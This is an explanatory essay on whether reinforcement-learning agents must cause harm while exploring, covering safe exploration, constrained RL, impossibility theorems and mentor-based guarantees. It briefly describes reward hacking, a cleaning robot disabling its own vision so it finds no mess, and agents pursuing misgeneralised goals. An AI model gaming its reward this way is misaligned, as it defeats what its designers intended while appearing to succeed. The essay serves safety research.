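# Whether an AI must behave badly to learn to behave well, and how exploration is told apart from harm

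## Exploration, harm and the ways a bad action can enter training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. The program, or agent, is in some situation (the state), picks one of the available actions, and receives a number (the reward) and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Learning means changing that rule to increase the total reward in the long run. The agent receives a reward only for the action it took, and nobody tells it which action would have been right.

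Training usually runs in episodes, each going from a starting state to some end, such as checkmate. A reset then returns the agent and its surroundings to a starting state. This erases the effects of earlier mistakes on the world, but not on the policy. A chess program that loses its queen in one game starts the next with all its pieces.

An agent that always took the action with the best record so far would stick with the first tolerable option it came across. To find anything better, it has to explore, which means taking an action that does not look best on present knowledge, or whose result is unknown, in a way that yields information. The crudest method is to take the top-rated action most of the time and a random one a small share of the time, say 10%.

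Some of these trials do harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and may hit someone working nearby.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where they called it "safe exploration". An agent that learns on its own must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand well. In an Atari game the worst outcome is some lost points, but a real helicopter can crash, and an agent can enter a state it cannot leave. They asked how to keep the consequences of exploratory actions from outweighing the long-term value of exploring, which leaves room for some harm. They were also fairly hopeful, because a little prior knowledge can make exploration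 safer. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

Whether an agent must behave badly to learn to behave well depends on what "bad" means and on how the bad action enters training. Whether an observer can tell a harmless trial from a step towards harm depends on the same two things. A very small example can show why.

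### A cliff on a grid

The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, part of a software library of practice environments, is a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, where the episode ends. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. The agent can move up, right, down or left. It loses 1 point for each step, except that a step into the cliff loses it 100 points and puts it back at the start.

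The shortest path takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right along the edge, one down. On 11 of the 13, a single wrong move means a fall. At the start cell that move is "right", and at each of the ten cells directly above the cliff it is "down". Suppose the agent has already learned this path and follows it, except that it acts at random 10% of the time. With four moves to pick from, the chance of the one bad move is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 at each exposed step. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975¹¹, or about 0.76, so the agent falls on about 24% of its straight runs. ("Straight" leaves out the random moves that merely take it off the path.)

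The agent learns nothing from these falls. Exactly eleven pairs of cell and move lead into the cliff, and the standard grid has no element of chance, so one fall per pair is enough to learn the result. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every pair, and has no hint beforehand, could learn something from each of eleven falls. A twelfth fall would look the same from outside and come from the same 10% rule, but it would yield no information.

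A path one row higher takes 15 steps. On it, the agent falls only if it randomly moves right from the start cell or makes two bad random moves close together, which happens in roughly 3% of runs. Whether the agent finds such a path depends on how it accounts for its own randomness. Q-learning, a common learning rule, rates each move as though the agent will make the best moves from then on. An agent using it settles on the edge path and keeps falling as long as the random moves continue. Another rule, Sarsa, rates each move by what the agent actually does next, including random moves. This is on-policy learning, which means learning from actions the current policy produced, and it leads to a longer path away from the edge. If the programmer gradually reduces the randomness to zero, both rules can lead to the edge path, which is then safe.

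### Four meanings of "undesirable"

When the agent falls on the grid, it loses 100 points and immediately returns to the start. Whether the fall counts as bad behaviour depends on which of four meanings we give the term.

An action can be undesirable because it earns a low score now, as when an agent wastes a move or loses a practice game of chess. Any agent that starts without a perfect policy will do some of this, and it is no cause for concern.

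It can mean damage that someone can repair, as when the robot arm dents a table or wears out its joints faster than necessary. The fall on the grid also counts, because the reset undoes it.

A bad action can also be a catastrophe, meaning harm that no later action can repair. An agent that steps off a simulated cliff can be reset, but the same move, based on the same estimate, is a catastrophe when a real robot makes it on a real cliff. The agent may also have entered a dead end, a state from which harm follows whatever it does next, some time before anything visibly goes wrong. But some irreversible actions are not harmful, such as a tailoring robot cutting cloth. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to definitions of safety that require the agent to be able to return from every state it enters, because these rule out good irreversible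 actions along with bad ones.

Lastly, it can mean a bad habit that training has rewarded. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes. It might disable its own vision so that it finds none. They call this reward hacking, which means that the agent scores well on the reward as written but defeats its purpose. More training tends to remove low-scoring moves, like those of the clumsy arm, but it entrenches reward hacking because the habit scores well on the only measure the agent has.

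### Five ways in

The simplest way for an agent to learn what is dangerous is to do the dangerous thing in the world, though it can get that information in other ways. A robot arm flails, hits something, and receives a low reward, which makes that movement less likely in future. In restricted cases, as OpenAI points out, people can prevent the harm with a fence around the robot or a switch that stops it when somebody comes near. The agent still behaves badly, but nobody is within reach when it does.

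An agent can take the bad action in a simulator. It still behaves badly, often many times, but this uses only computer time. Amodei and colleagues thought that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent learn about danger in simulation and then act conservatively outside it. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating people would push more training into the real world.

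An agent may be able to learn from recordings of what others have already done, including their mistakes. If it learns from an expert's recorded performance, it may need little exploration, or may only need to explore close to what the expert did. It can also learn from records of failures. A crash then happens once, to someone other than the learner, and any number of agents can train on the data. The crash still caused real harm, which is missed if only the learner's own actions are counted.

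A bad action can also enter training as a description, as in the tiger book, or as something imagined. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, built a training method on this idea for agents that do not know at first which states are unsafe. People give feedback on hypothetical behaviour, and the agent learns from their judgement to avoid states such as a ditch it could drive into, so nothing bad happens in the world. However, someone, or some procedure, still has to come up with the bad behaviour for a person to judge.

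Finally, designers can rule the action out in advance. Engineers can program a learning helicopter so that a fixed routine overrides the policy whenever it comes too close to the ground. They can also let a quadcopter explore freely while it is high enough that a person or another program would have time to rescue it. Such an agent may never learn that the ground is dangerous, because the rule already accounts for the danger. According to Amodei and colleagues, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubted that this would be true for an agent that runs a power grid. Designers can also ask a person to approve each risky action, but the agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to check.

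Whether an AI must behave badly to learn to behave well therefore depends on how it is trained. In a simulator, it may have to, with little consequence. If a rule covers every danger, it does not have to, but writing that rule is difficult. The question is hardest for an agent that acts in the world, where there is no reset and nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong.

### Limits on cost

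Researchers who want to keep harm down during learning need a way to state how much is too much. The most common one is constrained reinforcement learning. Besides the reward, the designer defines a cost, for instance 1 for every collision, and a limit on it. The problem then reads:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and limit.

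The obvious alternative is to subtract a fine from the reward for each collision. OpenAI illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for every crash. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray and colleagues add that if the fine is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. The designer can't know the right fine before training. In the constrained version, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. This is awkward because the algorithm raises the fine when the car has had too many collisions, so it relies on collisions to find the right fine.

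The cliff grid shows that an agent can satisfy such a limit and still fall. Let each fall have a cost of 1 and set the limit at 0.05 falls per episode. The edge path with 10% random moves fails, since an agent that restarts after every fall averages about 0.32 falls for each arrival at the goal. The path one row higher averages about 0.03 and passes. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows the agent to fall in roughly three episodes out of a hundred. That may be acceptable if the harm can be repaired, but not if it is catastrophic. Ray and colleagues list stricter forms, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, or on the average cost over the worst share of outcomes.

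The formula also leaves open when the limit applies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) separates two demands that the literature often conflates. "Safe exploration" requires the policy to respect the limits throughout training, while "safe convergence" requires this only of the final policy and suits training in a simulator. Two agents may both end on the higher path across the grid, one after eleven falls and the other after thousands, and a test of the final policy would give them the same score. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training.

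Papers can use the same wording whether they require safety only from the final policy or throughout learning. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the "zero-violation" policy is the one the algorithm returns when learning is over. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the cost limit at zero and proves that an idealised form of its method converges to zero cost, which is also a claim about the end of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limits from the first episode on. This requires the agent to begin with a policy that keeps strictly inside the limits, such as a cautious hand-written driving program. Without one, the guarantee weakens to a fixed bound on total violation over the whole of learning.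 Even the stronger guarantee concerns expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit without violating the guarantee.

Critics of the approach say that it only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and an agent will ignore any hazard its designer forgets. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards, and that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling widgets would not. That seems a fair reply to the worry about the effort of writing costs, but a weaker one to the worry about forgotten hazards. Either way, robots still need safeguards while they run, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), because a policy trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions.

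### Exploration across episodes and within them

The random 10% of moves on the grid come from the training algorithm, not the policy, and the engineer can switch them off when training ends. Exploration is not always this easy to separate from the policy, and in 2019 and 2020 the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated online what follows from that.

Hubinger began with newer training methods, in which an extra term in the training objective rewards varied behaviour and the exploring becomes part of what the policy learns. With added random moves, he argued, the safety question splits neatly in two. If the policy is safe without them, and the surroundings are forgiving enough on average, the combination is safe on average. Learned exploration leaves no separate policy to check. (The cliff shows how much the condition about forgiving surroundings has to carry. Without its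 random moves the agent on the edge path never falls.)

He also worried that an agent exploring as a means to its present goal gathers information about how to reach that goal, but not about whether it is the goal its designers intended. Suppose training has taught an agent to head for a green arrow in a maze, while the designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, exploration will make it better at finding the arrow, but it has no reason to try both places and find out which one the designers meant.

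Shah answered that Hubinger was conflating two kinds of exploration. Across episodes, an algorithm designed by people sends the agent to different parts of its environment to find out where the reward is. Within an episode, the policy itself tries to find out which situation it is in so it can act accordingly. His example of the second was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its trainers had varied the conditions from game to game, and it learned to go and check how much health a certain monster had in the current game. Shah also held that "safe exploration" already meant, in machine learning, that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, and that random moves don't meet that standard because they can lead into a trap.

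Hubinger accepted the distinction but objected to the definition, because what counts as an accident depends on the point of view. To an engineer, every unintended failure is an accident. To the agent, if it makes sense to speak of its goals at all, an accident is a failure to get what it was after, and preventing those just makes it more capable. He proposed defining safe exploration as better exploration *across* episodes, which can sacrifice the current episode to gain information. Shah kept to the engineer's point of view, which he thought sensible for current systems because people want to train a self-driving car without a single collision and can use what they know to guide the training.

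The distinction helps an observer interpret an agent's bad action. A fall caused by an injected random move is little evidence about the policy, and such falls stop when the engineer turns the randomness off. But if the policy chose a risky move to find something out, that behaviour is part of the policy and will remain when the policy is deployed. A reward for varied behaviour is harder to classify. Shah counted it as exploration across episodes because people designed it, yet the variety it produces is in the policy's own choices.

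A developer of Safety Gym who joined the discussion expected the boundary between episodes to disappear, since people learn without episodes. Hubinger partly agreed. Shah thought one could still ask whether the training process itself rewards exploration or the exploration comes from outside what that process rewards.

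## Proofs that some learners cannot avoid harm

An agent that acts in one unbroken run, with no episodes or resets, must continue from whatever situation its first try leads to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest example of this problem, called "Heaven or Hell", to show why learning from scratch can be hopeless. The agent must choose between two actions it has never tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it can observe beforehand tells it which is which.

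Suppose Heaven gives 1 point a step, Hell gives none, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that picks the left-hand action scores 1,000 if Heaven is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. Picking the right-hand action swaps the scores, and tossing a coin gives an average of 500 and an even chance of Hell. A cleverer agent does no better, because it can find out which action leads where only by taking one, and by then the knowledge is useless. On the cliff grid, an equally ignorant agent need fall no more than eleven times, since every fall returns it to the start.

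In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter described a version of the problem and concluded that no single system can do well in both worlds. Any proof that a learner does well must therefore assume something that rules the problem out, such as resets, prior knowledge or someone to ask.

### An agent that has to succeed everywhere

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that meets a certain standard of learning will keep making blind choices like this one until something destroys it or it has lost much of its power to act.

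In their setting, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the environment never restarts. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including chess, worlds full of dead ends, and a world that gives a reward only when the agent correctly labels the current step number "prime" or "composite".

The standard is called strong asymptotic optimality, and Lattimore and Hutter defined it in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far. Write V^π(h) for the average future reward that policy π can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less, and V*(h) for the most that any policy could expect. The agent meets the standard if, in every computable environment,

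V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history grows, with probability 1.

A weaker version asks only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

Both terms are calculated from the same history, including any mistakes in it. If the agent has reached a dead end, the best possible policy from there does just as badly, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues object that this definition makes an agent that has chosen Hell a success. Their objection is a good reason not to read "asymptotically optimal" as praise. It also makes the theorem more striking, because the standard doesn't penalize past mistakes, yet agents that meet it still come to ruin.

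In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed such an agent for the case where it looks only a bounded distance ahead. But Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no agent of this kind is computable, so a real program can at best approximate one.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, the agent cannot receive near-maximal reward forever, though it may still receive the maximum from time to time.

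The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a room with a lever, but pulls the lever five times and then never again. Consider a second world that is exactly like the real one until the sixth pull, after which every reward is the maximum forever. Since the agent never makes a sixth pull, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, pulling the lever has a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption, and the gap never closes. But the second world is computable, and the agent has to be optimal in every computable world. So it cannot have stopped after five pulls, or after any other number.

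Cohen and colleagues extend the same reasoning, one step at a time, to plans of any finite length. For a two-step plan, the second step leads to Heaven in the imagined world. An agent that keeps taking the first step is repeatedly one step away from Heaven in that world, and it cannot decline the second step every time. With probability 1, the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, even if nothing in the real world suggests that the plan is good.

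This can lead to the agent's destruction. Suppose a recurring situation offers a plan with at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent carries out this plan over and over. Its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity stops recurring. By the same reasoning, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

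When the event is the agent's own destruction, the second outcome is that the agent can no longer destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". A chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing, but a person or an autopilot normally has many ways to do so. Cohen and colleagues point out that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen is one. A real-world agent with no such means left would have lost much of its ability to act.

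The paper leaves "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event, including harm to others. If the event is "the agent kills a bystander", then the agent either eventually kills one or ends up in a situation where it no longer can.

### How fast the risky trials thin out

The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't give a time by which disaster occurs. An agent can keep exploring forever but do so less and less often, and whether it survives depends on how quickly its risky trials become less frequent.

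Suppose that an agent which has survived so far makes a fatal trial at step t with probability 1/t, starting from t = 2. It survives step 2 with probability ½, step 3 with probability ⅔, and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

By step 1,000, the risk at each step has fallen to 0.1%, but the chance that the agent is still alive is also 0.1%, and that chance goes to zero as the run continues.

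If the probability is 1/t² instead, the product is

¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1)/(2T)

which stays above one half however long the agent runs. The difference lies in what the risks add up to. The sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, whereas ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.645.

An engineer would prefer the 1/t² schedule, but an agent that must succeed in all environments cannot rely on it. Suppose the trial is pulling an untested lever, which kills the agent in one world but in another does nothing until some late step, after which a pull brings a high reward. An agent on the 1/t² schedule that has reached step 1,000 without pulling the lever has less than a 0.1% chance of ever pulling it. In the world with the reward, the agent will almost certainly miss it, and its value will stay below the best possible value. To close that gap, it has to keep trying the lever with probabilities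 that add up to infinity, so in the world where the lever kills, it will eventually pull the lever and die.

Even the 1/t schedule may explore too little to meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues note that random exploration at this rate can miss features of an environment that show up only at exponentially rare steps. If the lever is within reach only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of trying it are ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which add up to only 1, so the agent may never try it. The known asymptotically optimal agents therefore use more elaborate rules. Two of them, for example, explore according to how much they expect to learn. By the theorem, these agents too end up destroyed or incapacitated if the environment makes that possible.

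### Asking rarely, or doing nothing

Cohen and colleagues would leave exploration to a mentor, a person or system the learner can ask what to do instead of trying an action itself. A mentor can make safe learning possible, but only under certain conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in the worst case a learner that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor's own policy is perfectly safe.

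"Rarely" means that the share of steps at which the learner asks a question falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. At each step the learner sees a situation, which in the proof is a random number between 0 and 1, and picks one of two actions. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It can assume that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. A constant L limits how fast that safety can fall as the situations move apart.

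One can defeat such a learner by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and tossing a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. An answer about one section then gives no information about any other.

For example, suppose a learner takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions, with L = 1. In at least 9,000 sections it asks no question and can only guess, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. The assumption about similar situations keeps the average risk that a wrong action causes catastrophe down to 1 in 40,000, but over that many wrong actions the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000. A learner that followed the mentor's policy throughout would be certain to avoid it.

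The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that a learner that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. With far fewer sections, the learner could ask about all of them.

The result holds even if the learner knows every situation in advance. But it depends on the safe policy having no pattern, since the coin tosses force the learner to learn each section separately. The same paper gives an algorithm that succeeds while asking the mentor less and less often, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods.

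*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has nobody to ask but can abstain, which earns 0 and gives no information. Its other option is to commit to a ready-made policy that works well in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, the policy's reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit, but it can fall only at a bounded rate as the situations become stranger.

Suppose that every situation in a run of 1,000 steps is so strange that committing might earn 1 point each time or lose 999 each time. A learner that commits once to find out loses 999 points in the bad world, while one that never commits forgoes 1,000 points in the good world. Liaw and Plaut proved that if the strangeness grows with the length of the run in this way, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. The example is Heaven or Hell with an exit, and a learner that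 always takes the exit stays safe but never finds out which world it is in.

### Whether a real learner has to succeed everywhere

In all these proofs, the learner must cope with the worst world in some large collection, which a real learner may not have to do. A commenter on Cohen's blog post about the theorem, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, objected that the agent must perform well in any possible universe, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know that these laws will not change, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration.

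Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that "more realistic forms of uncertainty doom us to either forego knowledge" or destroy ourselves. A society that slowed some areas of science for fear of what it might discover would be giving up knowledge to avoid the risk of destruction.

The objection seems right about the proof. The lever argument works only because the agent has to do well in a world where the sixth pull opens Heaven, and an agent that can rule out this world beforehand has no reason to keep pulling. Cohen and colleagues state this condition: their result applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The reply defends the trade-off between learning and safety, which doesn't require such an extreme agent, since Heaven or Hell has only two possible worlds.

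An agent can also give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality and take whatever action has the highest expected reward. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this, starting with some degree of belief in every computable world. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether.

Cohen and colleagues work through a small case of this kind. A reliable lever gives a reward of ½ at every step. A doubtful lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to it always giving 0. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay. At the start, it assigns a 25% probability to the doubtful lever already giving 1, so trying that lever once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the reliable one. If the agent tries the doubtful lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward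 drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, even though the lever might start giving rewards at step 200.

One of the three recalls a childhood version of this. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

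Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, asked why the lesson was not simply to build agents that weigh the odds. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior (the beliefs it starts with), and that almost any policy is the best one under some prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the same point about AIXI, which may avoid dead ends or enter them depending on its prior. The paper argues that in fully general environments an agent "cannot guarantee safety on its own".

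The problem then becomes where the prior comes from. Rohin Shah, who agreed with the theorem, argued in the same discussion that some exploration is safe. He tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but is quite confident that they won't poison him. This seems right, though his confidence presumably depends a lot on other people having eaten those foods already. Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison with children. Parents spend years arranging a child's surroundings so that a mistake can break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things to avoid.

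### Learning, unlearning and relearning

A bad stage in learning can be a relapse rather than a harmful act. In what psychologists call U-shaped learning, a learner gets something right, then wrong, then right again. Children learning English, for example, may say "caught", then "catched", then "caught" again. In *When Unlearning Helps*, Baliga, Case and colleagues (2006) asked whether the relapse is an accident of human evolution or necessary for learning some things. They left the question about children open and proved theorems about a mathematical version.

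These theorems use Gold's model of language learning, in which the learner is a computer program. It receives the sentences of some language one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and gets no examples of incorrect sentences. After each sentence it guesses a grammar, which is a program that generates exactly the sentences of a language. It succeeds on a language if all its guesses are right from some point on, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point. The learner must succeed on every language in a class, since for a single language it could just print the right grammar from the start. The theorems concern wrong hypotheses rather than harmful acts, because the learner only guesses and a wrong guess hurts nobody.

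There are two main criteria of success. Explanatory learning requires the learner to settle permanently on one correct grammar. Behaviourally correct learning requires only that every guess from some point on generates the right language, so the learner may keep switching between correct grammars forever. The distinction matters because no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars generate the same language, so a learner may be unable to tell that its new grammar is equivalent to its old one.

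Baliga and colleagues proved that explanatory learning does not require relapses. If any program can learn a class of languages in this sense, some program can do so without ever abandoning a correct grammar. Their construction starts from an existing learner and tests whether its guesses are stable. A guess is unstable if further sentences of the guessed language could make the learner change its guess. The construction replaces each unstable guess with a grammar that generates every string, which is wrong for every language in the class. (Classes that include the language of all strings need a separate argument.) If the original learner was right, then wrong, then right again, its early correct guess was unstable, so the construction replaces it with a wrong one. This removes the relapse by making the new learner wrong for longer at the beginning.

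Under the looser standard of behaviourally correct learning, by contrast, some classes can be learned only by programs that sometimes drop a correct grammar and come back to it. This follows from a proof by Fulk, Jain and Osherson.

Later work studied vacillating learners, which may end up alternating among a limited number of correct grammars, say two or three. Raising the limit makes more classes learnable. Carlucci and Case, in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, give a short argument that this entire advantage depends on relapses. If a vacillating learner never relapses, a second program can copy each grammar the learner produces for the first time and otherwise repeat its own last guess. Once the learner has found a correct grammar, all its later guesses are correct, and only finitely many of them are new. The second program therefore settles on a single correct grammar, which means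 the class was already learnable by an explanatory learner.

Their example of a class that requires relapses is strange. Numbers stand for both sentences and grammars, so a language can contain the code of its own grammar. The class consists of the languages in which at least one of the two smallest numbers is such a code and no larger number is. A learner can master this class by vacillating between at most two correct grammars, but only with relapses. If the learner may use an unlimited number of correct grammars, it can avoid relapses on every class that is learnable with a limit of two. Some classes that are learnable with a limit of three or more require relapses even when the number is unlimited. Carlucci and Case suggest that relapses may be necessary for children too, if vacillation is a fair model of how they learn and some of what they have to learn resembles these classes.

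*Variations on U-shaped learning* (Carlucci, Jain and colleagues, 2006) examines whether learners ever need to return to a wrong guess they have dropped, which looks even less useful. Under both of the main criteria, some classes cannot be learned without doing this, but a learner never has to go from a wrong guess to a right one and then back to the same wrong one.

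## Proofs that learning without harm is possible, and what they assume

Proofs of safe learning get around Heaven or Hell by assuming the agent can learn about an action without taking it. It can ask someone, start from a policy that already works, infer what an action will do from the results of similar ones, or obey a rule an engineer wrote beforehand. In each case the knowledge of harm comes from a source other than the agent's own harmful trials, and the proof's guarantee depends on that knowledge being correct.

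### Asking a mentor

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance over the same run, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step. Most learning theory proves that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but this is not enough to rule out catastrophe. An agent whose risk averages one in a thousand over a million steps is practically certain to cause one.

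Plaut and colleagues, who proved that learners that rarely ask for help can be doomed, therefore multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. At step t the agent sees a situation xₜ and takes an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is then

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

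The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. As runs get longer, the total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help must both shrink to zero. As in the impossibility proof, the agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The proof again assumes that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations x and x′,

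|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side compares how safe two actions would be in situation x, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in x′. Their safety can differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, an agent in x that copies the mentor's action from x′ loses at most 0.2 percentage points of safety.

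The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and a weight for each. At randomly chosen steps it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. At other steps it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights. It takes the action this candidate proposes if the mentor has recommended the same action before in a similar enough situation, and otherwise queries the mentor.

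The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The added risk over the whole run is at most the number of mistakes times L times the permitted distance. The designer sets a smaller distance for longer runs, and because the distance shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, the total added risk goes to zero.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the mentor's policy now has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule brakes for a far obstacle but not for a near one. The coin-toss policies in the impossibility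 proof have a dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows with the length of the run. (With this measure, the proof also needs the situations to be reasonably spread out, so that an opponent cannot pick each one exactly.)

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare what each earns. This comparison counts everything the mentor would have earned in Heaven against an agent that has gone to Hell, whereas asymptotic optimality does not.

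The agent can earn less reward than the mentor because it acts worse in the states it visits or because it reaches worse states. The earlier result limits both. The algorithm doesn't use payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one in which the catastrophe is entering states the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on the added risk. Since that bound goes to zero, so does the shortfall per step.

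The agent's questions become less frequent only slowly, though. Their total number grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps an agent asks about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but more than 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a lot.

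A bigger problem is that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. For example, two spots on an X-ray might be 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the local generalization assumption fails for an agent that compares only sizes. Plaut and colleagues answer that the two spots would not count as similar under a better description, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. This is correct, but whoever supplies the distances must already know, in effect, which small differences are dangerous. Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor could be fatal. The agent would then have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some simple classes of policies.

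The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that copies a reckless surgeon has no regret in this sense. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires less skill from the mentor, here called an advisor, who acts in the agent's place whenever the agent delegates a step. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small chance of taking the action that is best in the long term, but it may otherwise be quite bad at the task. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses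 it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates, because the action might lead to a trap.

Delegating once is enough to solve a version of Heaven or Hell in which the agent has to repeat the good action at every step. Call the actions a and b, and suppose b is the trap. At the start, the agent has two hypotheses, one in which a is the trap and one in which b is, so it delegates. The advisor takes a. An advisor that avoids traps would never take a if a were the trap, so the agent discards that hypothesis and takes a on its own from then on.

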